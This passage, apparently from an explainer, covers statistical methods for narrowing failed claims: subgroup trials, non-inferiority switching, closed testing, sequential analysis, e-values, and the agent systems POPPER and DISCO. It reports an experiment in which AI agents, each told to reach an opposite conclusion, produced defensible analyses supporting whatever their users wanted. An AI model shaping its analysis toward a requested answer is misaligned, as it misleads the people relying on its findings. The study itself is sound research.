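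The next trial, the African-American Heart Failure Trial (A-HeFT), enrolled only patients who identified themselves as black. Taylor and colleagues, who reported the results in 2004, randomly assigned 1,050 patients to the drug combination or a placebo, on top of standard treatment. The main outcome was a score that combined deaths, hospital stays for heart failure and quality of life, and the drugs improved it (p = 0.01). The trial stopped early because 10.2% of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2% of the treated group (hazard ratio 0.57). Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, so the real effect may be smaller. The FDA approved the combination pill for black patients in 2005.

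PRAISE had a much stronger subgroup result (p < 0.001), but its narrowed claim failed on fresh data and this one passed. Two cases can't show how often either happens, but they suggest that a subgroup's p-value in a failed trial poorly predicts whether the narrowed claim will hold up on fresh data.

A-HeFT was a good test of whether the drugs help black patients with heart failure, and in Mayo's terms that claim passed a severe test. But the trial did not test whether the drugs help only black patients, or help them more than others, because it would have given the same result if the drugs worked equally well in everyone.

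A test of the restriction would have to enroll both groups and compare the size of the benefit, which is expensive. If the drugs did nothing for other patients, detecting the difference between two groups of equal size would take about four times as many people as detecting the effect in one group. An AI researcher can usually make a similar comparison for much less money by including the topics that the narrowed claim leaves out.

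### A reason for the boundary

The arguments for narrowing suggest two questions about a narrowed claim. Does the researcher have a reason for putting the boundary where it is, and does that reason predict something nobody has seen yet?

The first question alone is too easy to answer. People are good at explaining differences after the fact, and AI agents can now produce supporting analyses in bulk. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded using defensible methods, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. The results conflict less than the p-values suggest, because the first agent's estimate lies just inside the second agent's 95% confidence interval. Still, either agent could have given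 its user a respectable analysis supporting the conclusion the user wanted. Fa and Culjak conclude that agents should spend their effort trying to disprove claims, and that more analysis of old data cannot replace new experiments.

The second question is harder to answer. The researcher might restrict the probe to geography because, as Poulis and colleagues found, it works when judging a statement only requires recalling a fact, and the geography statements happened to be of this kind. This explanation predicts different results from a boundary based on subject.

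| New statements | Prediction if the subject matters | Prediction if recall matters |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, simple recall | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Geography, several steps of reasoning | Over 90% | Lower |
| Chemistry, simple recall | Lower | Over 90% |
| Chemistry, several steps of reasoning | Lower | Lower |

Another test on simple geography statements could not separate the two explanations, however many statements it used, but the two middle rows can. Existing results already count somewhat against the recall explanation, because the chemistry statements that Servedio and colleagues used mostly concern simple facts such as atomic numbers, and the probe scored only 70% on them. The researcher might answer that the model hasn't learned those facts. This narrows the claim again, but it also predicts that the probe will do well on the chemistry facts that the model gets right when asked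 directly.

A claim can fail this test and still be true. BiDil's defenders suggested that black patients have, on average, less active nitric oxide, which relaxes blood vessels and which the drugs help to supply. If so, the benefit should depend on a patient's nitric oxide and not on race itself, but A-HeFT's main comparison did not examine this. Doctors could still rely on the result for patients like those in the trial, but they had much less reason to withhold the drugs from everyone else.

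## When a weaker claim can be tested at no extra cost

On the third view, narrowing is sound as long as the researcher corrects for the extra chances of passing by luck, usually by testing each claim at a lower significance level. But some weaker claims can be tested without this correction, because testing them adds no chance of a false pass.

### Lowering the bar on the same data

Suppose the researcher claims that the truth probe is over 90% accurate, but the probe gets only 172 of 200 new statements right, or 86%. To check whether this score supports a given threshold, the researcher can calculate how often a probe whose accuracy exactly equals that threshold would get 172 or more right.

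| Threshold | Chance of 172 or more if real accuracy equals the threshold | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | Fail |
| 82% | 8% | Fail |
| 81% | 4.0% | Pass |
| 80% | 1.8% | Pass |

The chance reaches 5% at a threshold of about 81.3%, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. The claim "over 80%" therefore passes, but "over 90%" fails.

This looks like two tests, which could have up to a 10% chance of a false pass between them. In fact the total is still at most 5%. Let $\theta$ be the probe's real accuracy, $L$ the lower bound and $c$ any threshold. The claim "over $c$" passes if $c \le L$, and it is false if $\theta \le c$. A false pass therefore requires

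$$\theta \le c \le L$$

and this can only happen if $\theta \le L$. But $\theta \le L$ means that the probe has passed a test with the threshold set at its own real accuracy, and luck produces such a pass at most 5% of the time. The argument works for any $c$, so it covers every threshold at once.

For example, suppose the real accuracy is exactly 80%, so that both claims are false. The pass mark is 188 for "over 90%" and 170 for "over 80%". Any score that meets the higher pass mark also meets the lower one, so the chance of at least one false pass is the chance of scoring 170 or more, which is 4.3%. It would still be 4.3% if the researcher tried a hundred thresholds between 80% and 90%, or looked at the score before choosing to claim "over 81%".

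The same reasoning applies to the original claim about all six topics. The researcher calculates a bound for each topic and takes the lowest of the six as the bound for the claim "on every topic". This needs no correction for the number of topics, because the claim fails if any one topic fails. A draft of the FDA's guidance on trials with several outcomes likewise requires no correction when a drug must succeed on all of them, because nobody can pick out the most favorable result. However, requiring success on every topic lowers the test's power. If the probe's real accuracy is 95% on every topic, it passes "over 90%" on any one topic 80% of the time, but on all six only 26% of the time.

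A researcher can lower the threshold without adding to the risk of a false pass only if the data and the measure stay the same. Switching to AUC creates a second chance of a false pass, because the same data can give a lucky score on one measure but not on the other. Drawing new samples until one passes also breaks the bound's guarantee. Each sample's bound is sound on its own, but if the real accuracy is 80%, the highest of ten bounds wrongly passes the claim "over 80%" 36% of the time.

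### Superiority and non-inferiority in drug trials

Drug companies often want to fall back on a weaker claim in this way. Suppose a company runs a superiority trial, which tests whether a new drug cures more patients than an existing one. If the trial fails, the company may still want to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than an acceptable amount, called the margin. That can be worth showing if the new drug has milder side effects or is easier to take.

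Regulators usually judge both claims by a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference between the drugs. Suppose the interval runs from 2 percentage points worse to 6 points better. Superiority fails because the interval includes zero. With a margin of 5 points, non-inferiority passes because the whole interval lies above −5. The company has compared the same lower limit with zero and then with −5. That limit is above the true difference at most 2.5% of the time, whichever comparison the company makes.

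EMEA's *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (2000), guidance from the European Union's drug regulator, accepts this reasoning and sees no need for a statistical correction in either direction. Under the guidance, however, moving up from non-inferiority to superiority is fairly easy, while moving down is hard unless the company set an acceptable margin before the trial. EMEA points out that a company choosing a margin after seeing the data can always find one that gives a pass, and can usually find plausible arguments for it.

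This is consistent with the proof that a researcher can choose the threshold after seeing the score. The proof covers the statement "the new drug is at most 2 points worse", which is sound however the company arrived at it, but not the judgment that 2 points is acceptable, which the data can bias. EMEA gives an example from trials that check whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in similar amounts, where the ratio conventionally has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A company whose interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15 may claim the tighter range, but one whose interval runs from 0.75 to 1.20 may not widen the limits to fit.

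The truth probe has the same problem. After 172 correct answers, the claim that it is over 81% accurate is sound. Whether 81% is good enough depends on what the probe is for, and a researcher who first required 90% should explain why a lower accuracy is now enough.

Another weakness of moving down is that a badly run trial can make non-inferiority easier to show, though it makes superiority harder. If patients skip their pills or doctors record results carelessly, the two drugs will look more alike than they are. Similarly, if an AI evaluation has careless graders or questions that are far too hard, a new model and an old one will get similar scores whatever their real abilities. This is a particular concern when the claim is that the new model is no more dangerous.

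The regulator, now called EMA, has since become stricter. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is meant to replace the 2000 guidance, says that changing the objective from superiority to non-inferiority after a trial has started is "rarely acceptable" and is often an attempt to rescue a failed trial. It also rejects settling for whatever margin a trial can meet. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important difference, EMA wants the company to acknowledge that it cannot show what it intended to.

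The draft also warns that reading a conclusion off the confidence interval amounts to testing one margin after another, which can raise the error rate if the trial goes on to test other outcomes. The FDA's final guidance, from 2022, explains why with an example. Suppose a drug is non-inferior but not superior on its main outcome, and is not even non-inferior on a second outcome. Once non-inferiority on the main outcome has passed, the company has two false claims left to test. If it tests both at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false pass can be close to 10%. The company can therefore test several thresholds without adjusting for multiple tests while the claims follow a single order from weak to strong, but it has to adjust once a pass leaves more than one claim to test next.

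### Restricting the scope

A researcher can also restrict the scope without raising the chance of a false pass above 5%, if they name the narrower scope in advance. Suppose they register "over 90% on geography" as the fallback if "over 90% on every topic" fails. The original claim cannot pass unless the geography claim passes too. If the geography claim is false, any false pass therefore requires it to pass by luck, which has at most a 5% chance. If the geography claim is true, only the original claim can pass falsely, again with at most a 5% chance. This doesn't work if the original claim was about the average over all topics, because high scores on other topics could let it pass even when the geography claim fails.

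A researcher who picks the topic after seeing the scores is more likely to get a false pass, because each topic is a separate chance to pass by luck. With three topics and independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass is 14%.

Closed testing, a method from 1976, brings this back to 5%. The researcher starts with a null hypothesis for each topic, that accuracy is 90% or lower, and then adds every combination, such as "90% or lower on both geography and history". Geography, history and chemistry give seven null hypotheses in all. The researcher tests each one at the 5% level and accepts the claim about geography only if the tests reject every null hypothesis that includes geography.

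Suppose the probe is over 90% on geography but not on history or chemistry. Then the combined null hypothesis for those two topics is true, and its test rejects it at most 5% of the time. The researcher can accept either false claim only by rejecting that hypothesis, so the chance of accepting at least one of them is also at most 5%. The same reasoning applies whichever claims are false, because one of the combinations contains exactly those claims.

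Closed testing needs a test for each combination of null hypotheses. The simplest is the Bonferroni test, which rejects a combination of $m$ null hypotheses if the smallest of their p-values is at most $0.05/m$. If all $m$ are true, each p-value has at most a $0.05/m$ chance of being that small. These chances add up to at most 5%, so the chance of wrongly rejecting the combination is at most 5%, however the results are correlated.

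Suppose the p-values are 0.012 for geography, 0.20 for history and 0.60 for chemistry. The table shows the four null hypotheses that include geography, and what would happen if geography's p-value were 0.03 instead.

| Accuracy is 90% or lower on | Cut-off for the smallest p-value | Geography has p = 0.012 | Geography has p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, history and chemistry | 0.0167 | Rejected | Not rejected |
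| Geography and history | 0.025 | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Geography and chemistry | 0.025 | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Geography | 0.05 | Rejected | Rejected |

The geography claim passes with a p-value of 0.012 but fails with 0.03, although 0.03 would have been enough if geography had been the only topic or the one named in advance. History and chemistry fail in both cases because the smaller of their p-values, 0.20, is above the cut-off of 0.025 for the pair.

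A shortcut gives the same answers without going through the combinations. Holm (1979) showed in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* that the researcher can sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/3, the second with 0.05/2 and the third with 0.05, stopping at the first failure. In the first case, 0.012 is below 0.0167, so geography passes, but 0.20 is above 0.025, so history fails and the researcher stops. In the second case, the smallest p-value, 0.03, is above 0.0167, so nothing passes.

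Holm's method always accepts at least as many claims as a plain Bonferroni correction, which would use a cut-off of 0.0167 for all three p-values. The FDA draft gives an example with p-values of 0.012, 0.016, 0.026 and 0.055. Bonferroni accepts only the first claim, while Holm also accepts the second, because its cut-off rises from 0.0125 to 0.0167 once the first claim has passed. Both methods set the same cut-off for the first claim, so Holm doesn't help a researcher who is looking for just one version of a failed claim that passes.

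With 200 statements per topic, the pass mark for the best of three topics rises from 188 to 190. A probe whose real accuracy on that topic is 95% would then pass 58% of the time instead of 80%. The researcher could recover the lost power by using more statements.

### Reserving some error for a later claim

Another way to avoid a correction is to fix the order of the claims. In fixed-sequence testing, the researcher lists the claims before the results exist, tests them in that order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The total risk of accepting a false claim stays at 5% because the researcher can reach a second false claim only if the first one passes by luck.

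This rules out most narrowing, which starts after a claim has failed. In an FDA example, a trial has p-values of 0.59 for its first outcome and 0.001 for its second. The second result does not count under a fixed sequence because the first outcome failed. It would have passed a plain Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.025 for two outcomes. A researcher using a fixed sequence should therefore start with the claim most likely to pass, such as one about geography, and work up to more ambitious ones.

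This rule doesn't apply to lowering a threshold, because the claims are nested. Any score that passes "over 90%" also passes "over 80%", so the researcher would get the same result by testing the weaker claim first and working up, with the apparent failure coming last.

The fallback procedure, described in *The Fallback Procedure for Evaluating a Single Family of Hypotheses* (Wiens and Dmitrienko, 2005), allows testing to continue after a failure. The researcher fixes an order and divides the 5% among the claims in advance. If a claim passes, its share is added to the next claim's. If it fails, its share is lost, but the next claim can still be tested with its own share.

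Suppose the researcher registers accuracy as the main measure of the probe, with AUC as a fallback, and splits the 5% significance level into 4% for accuracy and 1% for AUC. If the accuracy claim passes, the researcher can test the AUC claim at the full 5%. If it fails, the AUC claim needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. When both claims are false, the chance that accuracy passes is at most 4% and the chance that AUC passes after accuracy fails is at most 1%, so the chance that either passes is at most 5%. Wiens and Dmitrienko prove the guarantee for longer lists by showing that the procedure is a form of closed testing. They recommend it as an alternative to a fixed sequence when the test of the first claim might lack power.

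The fallback procedure suits researchers who can guess how their claim might fail. Testing the main claim at 4% instead of 5% barely reduces the test's power. But the reserved 1% can only be used to test the fallback claim the researcher wrote down beforehand. If the claims about accuracy and AUC both fail and the researcher then thinks of a third measure, none of the 5% is left for testing it.

The PRAISE trials show the limits of this kind of correction. If the investigators had reserved a 1% significance level for the nonischemic patients, the claim about them would have passed easily, and the second trial would still have found no benefit. A correction limits how often false claims pass within a study, but it does not account for the subgroups that researchers examine in other trials.

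### Choosing the claims after seeing the results

Researchers often can't say in advance which group of claims will look interesting. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) presents a method that lets them choose claims freely after seeing the data and then calculate how many of those claims could be false. With other methods, the procedure determines which claims to accept.

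The method starts with ordinary closed testing on the full list of claims. The researcher then picks any set of claims and finds the largest group within it whose combined null hypothesis the procedure did not reject. With 95% confidence, the number of false claims in the chosen set is at most the size of that group. If there were more false claims, the procedure would have rejected a true null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. This 5% error rate applies to all possible sets together, so the researcher can compare any number of sets and keep the best one.

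Goeman and Solari give an example with four p-values: 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. None passes at the 5% level, even without a correction. But several fairly small p-values together are unlikely if every null hypothesis is true. Fisher's method measures this by adding up $-2\ln p$ for the claims in a combination. The total for the second and third claims is 10.2, above the cut-off of 9.5 for a pair. The procedure rejects every pair among the first three claims, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least two of the three are true, though not which two.

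In another example, which is close to narrowing by scope, a drug trial yielded p-values for 16 possible side effects, the smallest of them 0.02. None of the 16 is statistically significant after standard corrections for multiple testing. A researcher might notice that three of the lower p-values belong to digestive tract problems: diarrhea (0.04), nausea and vomiting (0.04), and stomatitis, an inflammation of the mouth (0.08). The method supports the claim that the drug causes at least one of these three, even though the researcher noticed the theme only after seeing the results.

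This example assumes that the 16 tests are independent. Goeman and Solari admit that this is open to dispute, since a patient with one of these problems may well have another. The assumption is more reasonable when a researcher tests a finished probe on separate sets of statements about each topic. If the results are correlated, researchers can test the combinations in other ways.

Choosing a set after seeing the data usually leads to a weaker conclusion than naming it in advance. In a study of 22 men, a standard search picked waist, forearm, height and thigh from ten body measurements as predictors of weight. After correcting for the search, the method could guarantee only that at least one of the four was a real predictor. If the researchers had named those four beforehand, it would have guaranteed at least two. Goeman and Solari call the difference surprisingly small, but it would matter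 to someone who needed all four to be real.

The probe's researcher could use the method to test 20 topics and then, after seeing the results, restrict the claim to the sciences. The result might be that the probe is over 90% accurate on at least three of the five science topics. The data would support that claim, but it is weaker than "over 90% on the sciences", and a user couldn't tell from it which topics to avoid.

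The method also requires a finite list of claims that the researcher could have written down beforehand. The researcher can choose from the list late but can't add to it. Researchers think of many narrowed claims only after studying a failure, and for these they need a way to budget for an open-ended series of tests.

### The cost of each kind of narrowing

For a researcher who stays with one set of test results, the three kinds of narrowing have these costs:

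| Kind of narrowing | Cost on the same data | In the probe example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the bar | None, though the data cannot show that the lower bar is good enough | 172 of 200 passes "over 80%" at the usual 5% level |
| Restricting the scope to a topic named in advance | None, if the original claim was about every topic | Geography needs a p-value of 0.05 or less |
| Restricting the scope to the best topic | A stricter level, depending on how many topics the researcher could have picked | The best of three topics needs 0.0167 or less |
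| Changing to a measure named in advance | The share of the 5% reserved for it | After accuracy fails, AUC needs 0.01 or less if the researcher reserved 1% |
| Changing to the better of two measures | A stricter level for both | The better one needs 0.025 or less |
| Changing to a measure chosen freely after the results | Unknown, because nobody can list the measures the researcher might have chosen | No valid cut-off without fresh data |

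## Setting an error budget for a series of changing claims

A researcher can cap the total risk of a false pass by testing each claim on fresh data and deciding beforehand how much of that risk to allow each test. This works even if the researcher thinks of each new claim only after studying the last failure.

Decades ago, statisticians working on clinical trials solved the problem of testing the same claim repeatedly as more data come in. Replacing the claim is a different problem, and it uses more of the error budget.

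### Testing one claim repeatedly as data accumulate

Suppose the researcher tests whether the truth probe is over 90% accurate on geography after 40 statements, again after 80, and so on up to 200, and stops at the first pass. The chance of a false pass grows with each look, though more slowly than with separate tests.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast in 1969. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount that the early work was too mathematical for most clinical researchers, and that McPherson later put the problem more simply in a two-page note. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for a trial of two equally good treatments:

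| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false pass if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Ten separate tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass. With 1,000 looks the chance is 53%, and with unlimited looks a false pass is eventually certain.

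The last column shows Pocock's correction, which applies the same stricter significance level at every look. Pocock tried it on data from a lymphoma trial, as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other (p = 0.039). This difference would have been significant in a single planned test but not at the five-look level of 0.0158, and Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive". Few investigators took such precautions at the time. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 had analyzed interim results, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had no such rule.

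Pocock's correction reduces the power of a trial that runs its full course, because the last look has to meet the same strict level as the first. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a schedule with very strict levels early on and looser ones later. For five looks, the level rises from about 0.000005 at the first to 0.041 at the last, so a trial that never stops early loses little power.

Lan and DeMets made the schedule flexible in 1983. Their spending function, $f(t)$, sets how much of the 5% the researcher may have used by the time a fraction $t$ of the planned data is in. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) gives the two common versions, which for a one-sided test at the 5% level are

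$$f_{\text{Pocock}}(t) = 0.05\,\ln\big(1 + (e-1)t\big), \qquad f_{\text{OBF}}(t) = 2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Halfway through the data, the Pocock version has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the O'Brien-Fleming version only 0.6. The researcher has to fix the function beforehand but not the number or timing of the looks.

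Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial that used a spending function and tested whether mechanically removing the clot helps stroke patients. The investigators stopped after following up 174 of a planned 690 patients because the p-value of 0.004 was below the threshold of 0.0125 that their plan set for that point.

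These methods don't cover a change of claim. A level of 1.58% is enough for five looks only because the looks share data. If a researcher tested five different false claims at that level, each on fresh data, the chance of at least one passing would be 7.7%.

### Dividing the 5% among an unlimited number of claims

The simplest budget for changing claims gives the original claim half of the 5%, the next claim half of what remains, and so on:

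$$0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.00625 + \dots = 0.05$$

As with a Bonferroni correction, the chance of any false pass is at most the sum of the claims' shares of the error budget. This holds however many claims the researcher tests, even if they choose each one based on all the earlier results.

Suppose each claim is that the probe is over 90% accurate on some new topic, and the researcher tests each claim on 200 new statements. The last column shows how often the claim passes if the probe's real accuracy on that topic is 95%.

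| Claim | Level | Pass mark out of 200 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 189 | 70% |
| First narrowing | 1.25% | 190 | 58% |
| Second | 0.63% | 191 | 45% |
| Third | 0.31% | 192 | 33% |
| Fourth | 0.16% | 192 | 33% |
| Fifth | 0.08% | 193 | 21% |

With 200 statements, a single test at the full 5% level would have had 80% power. By the fifth narrowing, the researcher would need about 500 statements to reach the same power. That is practical when testing a probe, but often not when running a clinical trial or paying experts to grade answers.

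The shares can follow any schedule, not just halving, as long as the researcher fixes it in advance and the total is no more than 5%. A researcher who expects to learn a lot from the first failure could give the original claim 0.5% and its replacement 2.5%. But the shares in an endless series must eventually shrink towards zero, or their total would exceed 5%.

### Earning error back

Some methods add to the error budget each time a researcher accepts a claim. They can do this because most of them control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false, rather than the chance of accepting even one false claim. A lab that has accepted 40 true claims can accept a couple of false ones and still meet this standard.

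Foster and Stine introduced the idea in 2008 as alpha-investing, after the usual symbol for the significance level. *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes it as treating a series of tests like a series of investments. The researcher starts with some wealth, say 5 points. A failed test at level $\alpha_j$ costs $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$, which is slightly more than the level itself, and a pass earns up to 5 points. Suppose the researcher always risks half of what is left:

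| Test | Level | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | Fail | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2% | Fail | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.6% | Pass | 6.25 |
| 4 | 3.0% | | |

Without the pass, the fourth test would have had a level of only 0.3%.

In LORD, a later method, each pass adds to the error budget. The method spreads that addition over later tests, so the test levels jump after a pass and then decline. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that SAFFRON, a successor to LORD, also uses none of the budget on a test whose p-value falls below a preset mark, such as 0.5, so only clear failures reduce the budget. In exchange, when the mark is 0.5, each pass after the first adds 2.5 points instead of 5, and the first adds less.

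These methods also differ in what they guarantee. The original alpha-investing controls a modified false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false acceptances divided by the expected number of acceptances. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) reports that LORD and SAFFRON control this modified rate as long as each p-value is valid given the earlier results, which fresh data can ensure. Earlier proofs for the ordinary false discovery rate required independent p-values, and the paper extends those proofs to some positively correlated p-values. When each failure shapes the next claim, the p-values may not meet either condition.

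None of this helps much with narrowing a single claim. Someone who keeps narrowing until a version passes earns back no error budget until then, because every earlier test failed. They also accept at most one claim, so the share of accepted claims that are false is either 0 or 1. The false discovery rate is then the chance of a false pass, which is what the stricter standard limits.

When a lab tests many claims, a limit on the share of its accepted claims that are false applies to the list as a whole and doesn't protect each individual claim. If the lab establishes 19 obvious facts and then accepts a false twentieth claim, only 5% of its accepted claims are false, but that doesn't help someone who wanted to rely on the twentieth.

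### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values are a newer measure of evidence than p-values and suit open-ended testing better. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or worse than fair if the hypothesis were true. The more money the gambler ends up with, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

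Consider the null hypothesis that the probe's accuracy on geography is 90% or lower. The gambler multiplies the money by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, for each statement the probe gets right, and by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, for each one it gets wrong. If the real accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1$$

If the accuracy is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

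By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. At the 5% level, the threshold is $20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, they would have more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible when every bet is fair or worse.

After 188 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, the gambler has

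$$1.0556^{188} \times 0.5^{12} \approx 6.3$$

This is less than the $20 needed, although the same score passes an ordinary test planned for 200 statements, with a p-value of 0.032. But the researcher can keep testing without the correction that an ordinary p-value would need for the extra look at the data. If the probe gets 95 of the next 100 statements right, the money grows to about $34 and the claim passes.

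A researcher who already has a p-value can convert it into an e-value, for example by

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. A single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20.

### What a product of e-values supports

When the researcher switches to a new claim, the e-value from the old claim can't be multiplied into the e-value for the new one. Suppose they test the claim about geography and get an e-value of 12, which is below the threshold of 20. They switch to the claim that the probe is over 90% accurate on history, and new data give an e-value of 2. The product is 24, which is above 20, but it doesn't support the claim about history because the 12 came from testing the claim about geography.

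**The product of e-values from different claims is evidence that at least one of their null hypotheses is false, not evidence for the last claim in particular.** If the probe's accuracy is 90% or lower on both topics, the expected value of the product is at most 1. A product of 24 is therefore evidence that the probe is over 90% accurate on at least one topic. If it were 95% accurate on geography and 85% on history, enough geography statements could raise the product above any threshold. The evidence for the history claim is its own e-value, which is 2. Because this was the researcher's second claim, the halving budget would require an e-value of 1/0.0125, or 80.

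The product does support the last claim if that claim is strictly weaker than the ones before it. If "over 80%" is false, then "over 90%" is false too, so a bet against the null hypothesis for "over 90%" is also a fair or losing bet when "over 80%" is false. A researcher who weakens the claim this way may carry the money forward without splitting the 5% error budget. This helps after a near miss but not after a clear failure. If the probe gets only 172 of 200 statements right, the gambler who bet on "over 90%" is left with less than a hundredth of a cent, and new data would have to multiply that by almost 500,000 to support the weaker claim.

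POPPER, a system that uses AI agents to test hypotheses, depends on the same logic. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) start with a broad claim, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein. One agent proposes an experiment on existing datasets after seeing only their row and column names and short descriptions. A language model checks that the experiment is relevant, and another agent runs the analysis and computes a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier experiments. With a 10% error rate, the claim passes when the product reaches 10.

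| Experiment on ZAP70 | P-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions with proteins in the Interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the activity of genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Inherited variants that affect the gene's activity | None | |
| Rare variants linked to related immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The third experiment produced no p-value. The final total matches the formula with $\kappa = 0.5$ if we give that experiment a p-value of 1, which halves the money.

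Huang and colleagues avoid the problem with changing claims by keeping the main claim fixed and requiring every experiment's null hypothesis to be true whenever the main claim's null hypothesis is true. Evidence from an experiment counts for the main claim only if the experiment meets this requirement, which is hard to be sure of. For example, a gene could affect immune traits without regulating Interleukin-2, in which case the fourth experiment could succeed even if the main claim were false.

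The relevance check matters greatly in practice. Huang and colleagues shuffled datasets so that the main claims were false, then counted how often POPPER accepted them.

| Benchmark | False passes with the relevance check | False passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (claims from six fields) | 10% | 13% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8% | 34% |
| Interferon-gamma | 9% | 30% |

With the check, POPPER accepted about 60% of the true claims. The results depended on the model running POPPER. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate of false passes on the Interleukin-2 claims was 78%.

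The check isn't perfect either. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed experiments as strongly implied by the main claim, while human reviewers passed 77%. Shuffled data may also make POPPER look safer than it is, because shuffling tends to remove related effects along with the one being tested. In real data, a false claim often has related claims that are true.

POPPER can change the experiment any number of times, but not the main claim. If it fails to validate a claim about immune cells in general and the researcher narrows the claim to one type of immune cell, the new claim needs its own evidence total and its own share of the error budget.

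### DISCO: a search with a fixed budget of queries

DISCO, a method from Google DeepMind, allows a more open-ended search. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for patterns in other models' behavior. For example, one agent found that an image generator draws orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. An agent can test a hypothesis, drop it and propose another until it has used a fixed number of queries.

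Madras and colleagues first tried five existing methods without any statistical correction. They retested each reported pattern on about 100 fresh queries and estimated false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the method. The simplest method, asking the target model about its own behavior, produced a claim that GPT-image-2 was bad at mirroring complicated patterns, but when tested, it succeeded 99 times out of 100.

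They then added the standard correction for e-values, called eBH. It sorts the hypotheses by e-value and accepts the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

Here $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ is the number of hypotheses and $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate. If an agent may test up to 30 hypotheses and the target is 10%, a single accepted hypothesis must have an e-value of at least 300, while five accepted together must each have at least 60. Unlike the guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON, this guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related, so it suits narrowed versions of one claim.

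The correction brought the false discovery rates down to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Stricter cut-offs may not explain all of this loss, because the correction also required setting aside half of the queries for testing.

eBH is also wasteful because it requires $K$ in advance. An agent that could test 30 hypotheses but tests only 12 still has to meet the cut-offs for 30. With $K = 12$, five accepted hypotheses would need e-values of only 24 each. But setting $K$ to the number actually tested can break the guarantee, because an agent might stop proposing hypotheses whenever a false one has a high e-value by chance. Stopping then would keep the cut-off low and make the false hypothesis more likely to be accepted.

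DISCO uses the actual number and protects the guarantee by restricting the agent. When the agent first chooses a hypothesis, it must also choose the statistical test and the baseline before it generates any queries, and it can't change them later. The agent also can't test a hypothesis again once its e-value reaches 50 or it has been through three rounds of queries. In the experiments, the agent also abandoned any hypothesis whose e-value fell below 0.99.

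The remaining restriction limits the feedback the agent gets when choosing what to test next. It sees the earlier hypotheses, how many rounds each has had, and whether the evidence for each is weak, moderate or strong, but not the target model's answers or the exact e-values. Madras and colleagues also ran a version that shows the agent everything but has a weaker guarantee, and their main results average the two versions.

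| Method, with a 10% target | True discoveries per run, text tasks | True discoveries per run, image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| eBH with the number of hypotheses fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Accepting any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less for all three methods. The last method does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate, and it exceeded its target in simulations where real patterns were rare. DISCO has a guarantee, but it allows a chance of about 3%, on average, that a false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 50 and escapes the control.

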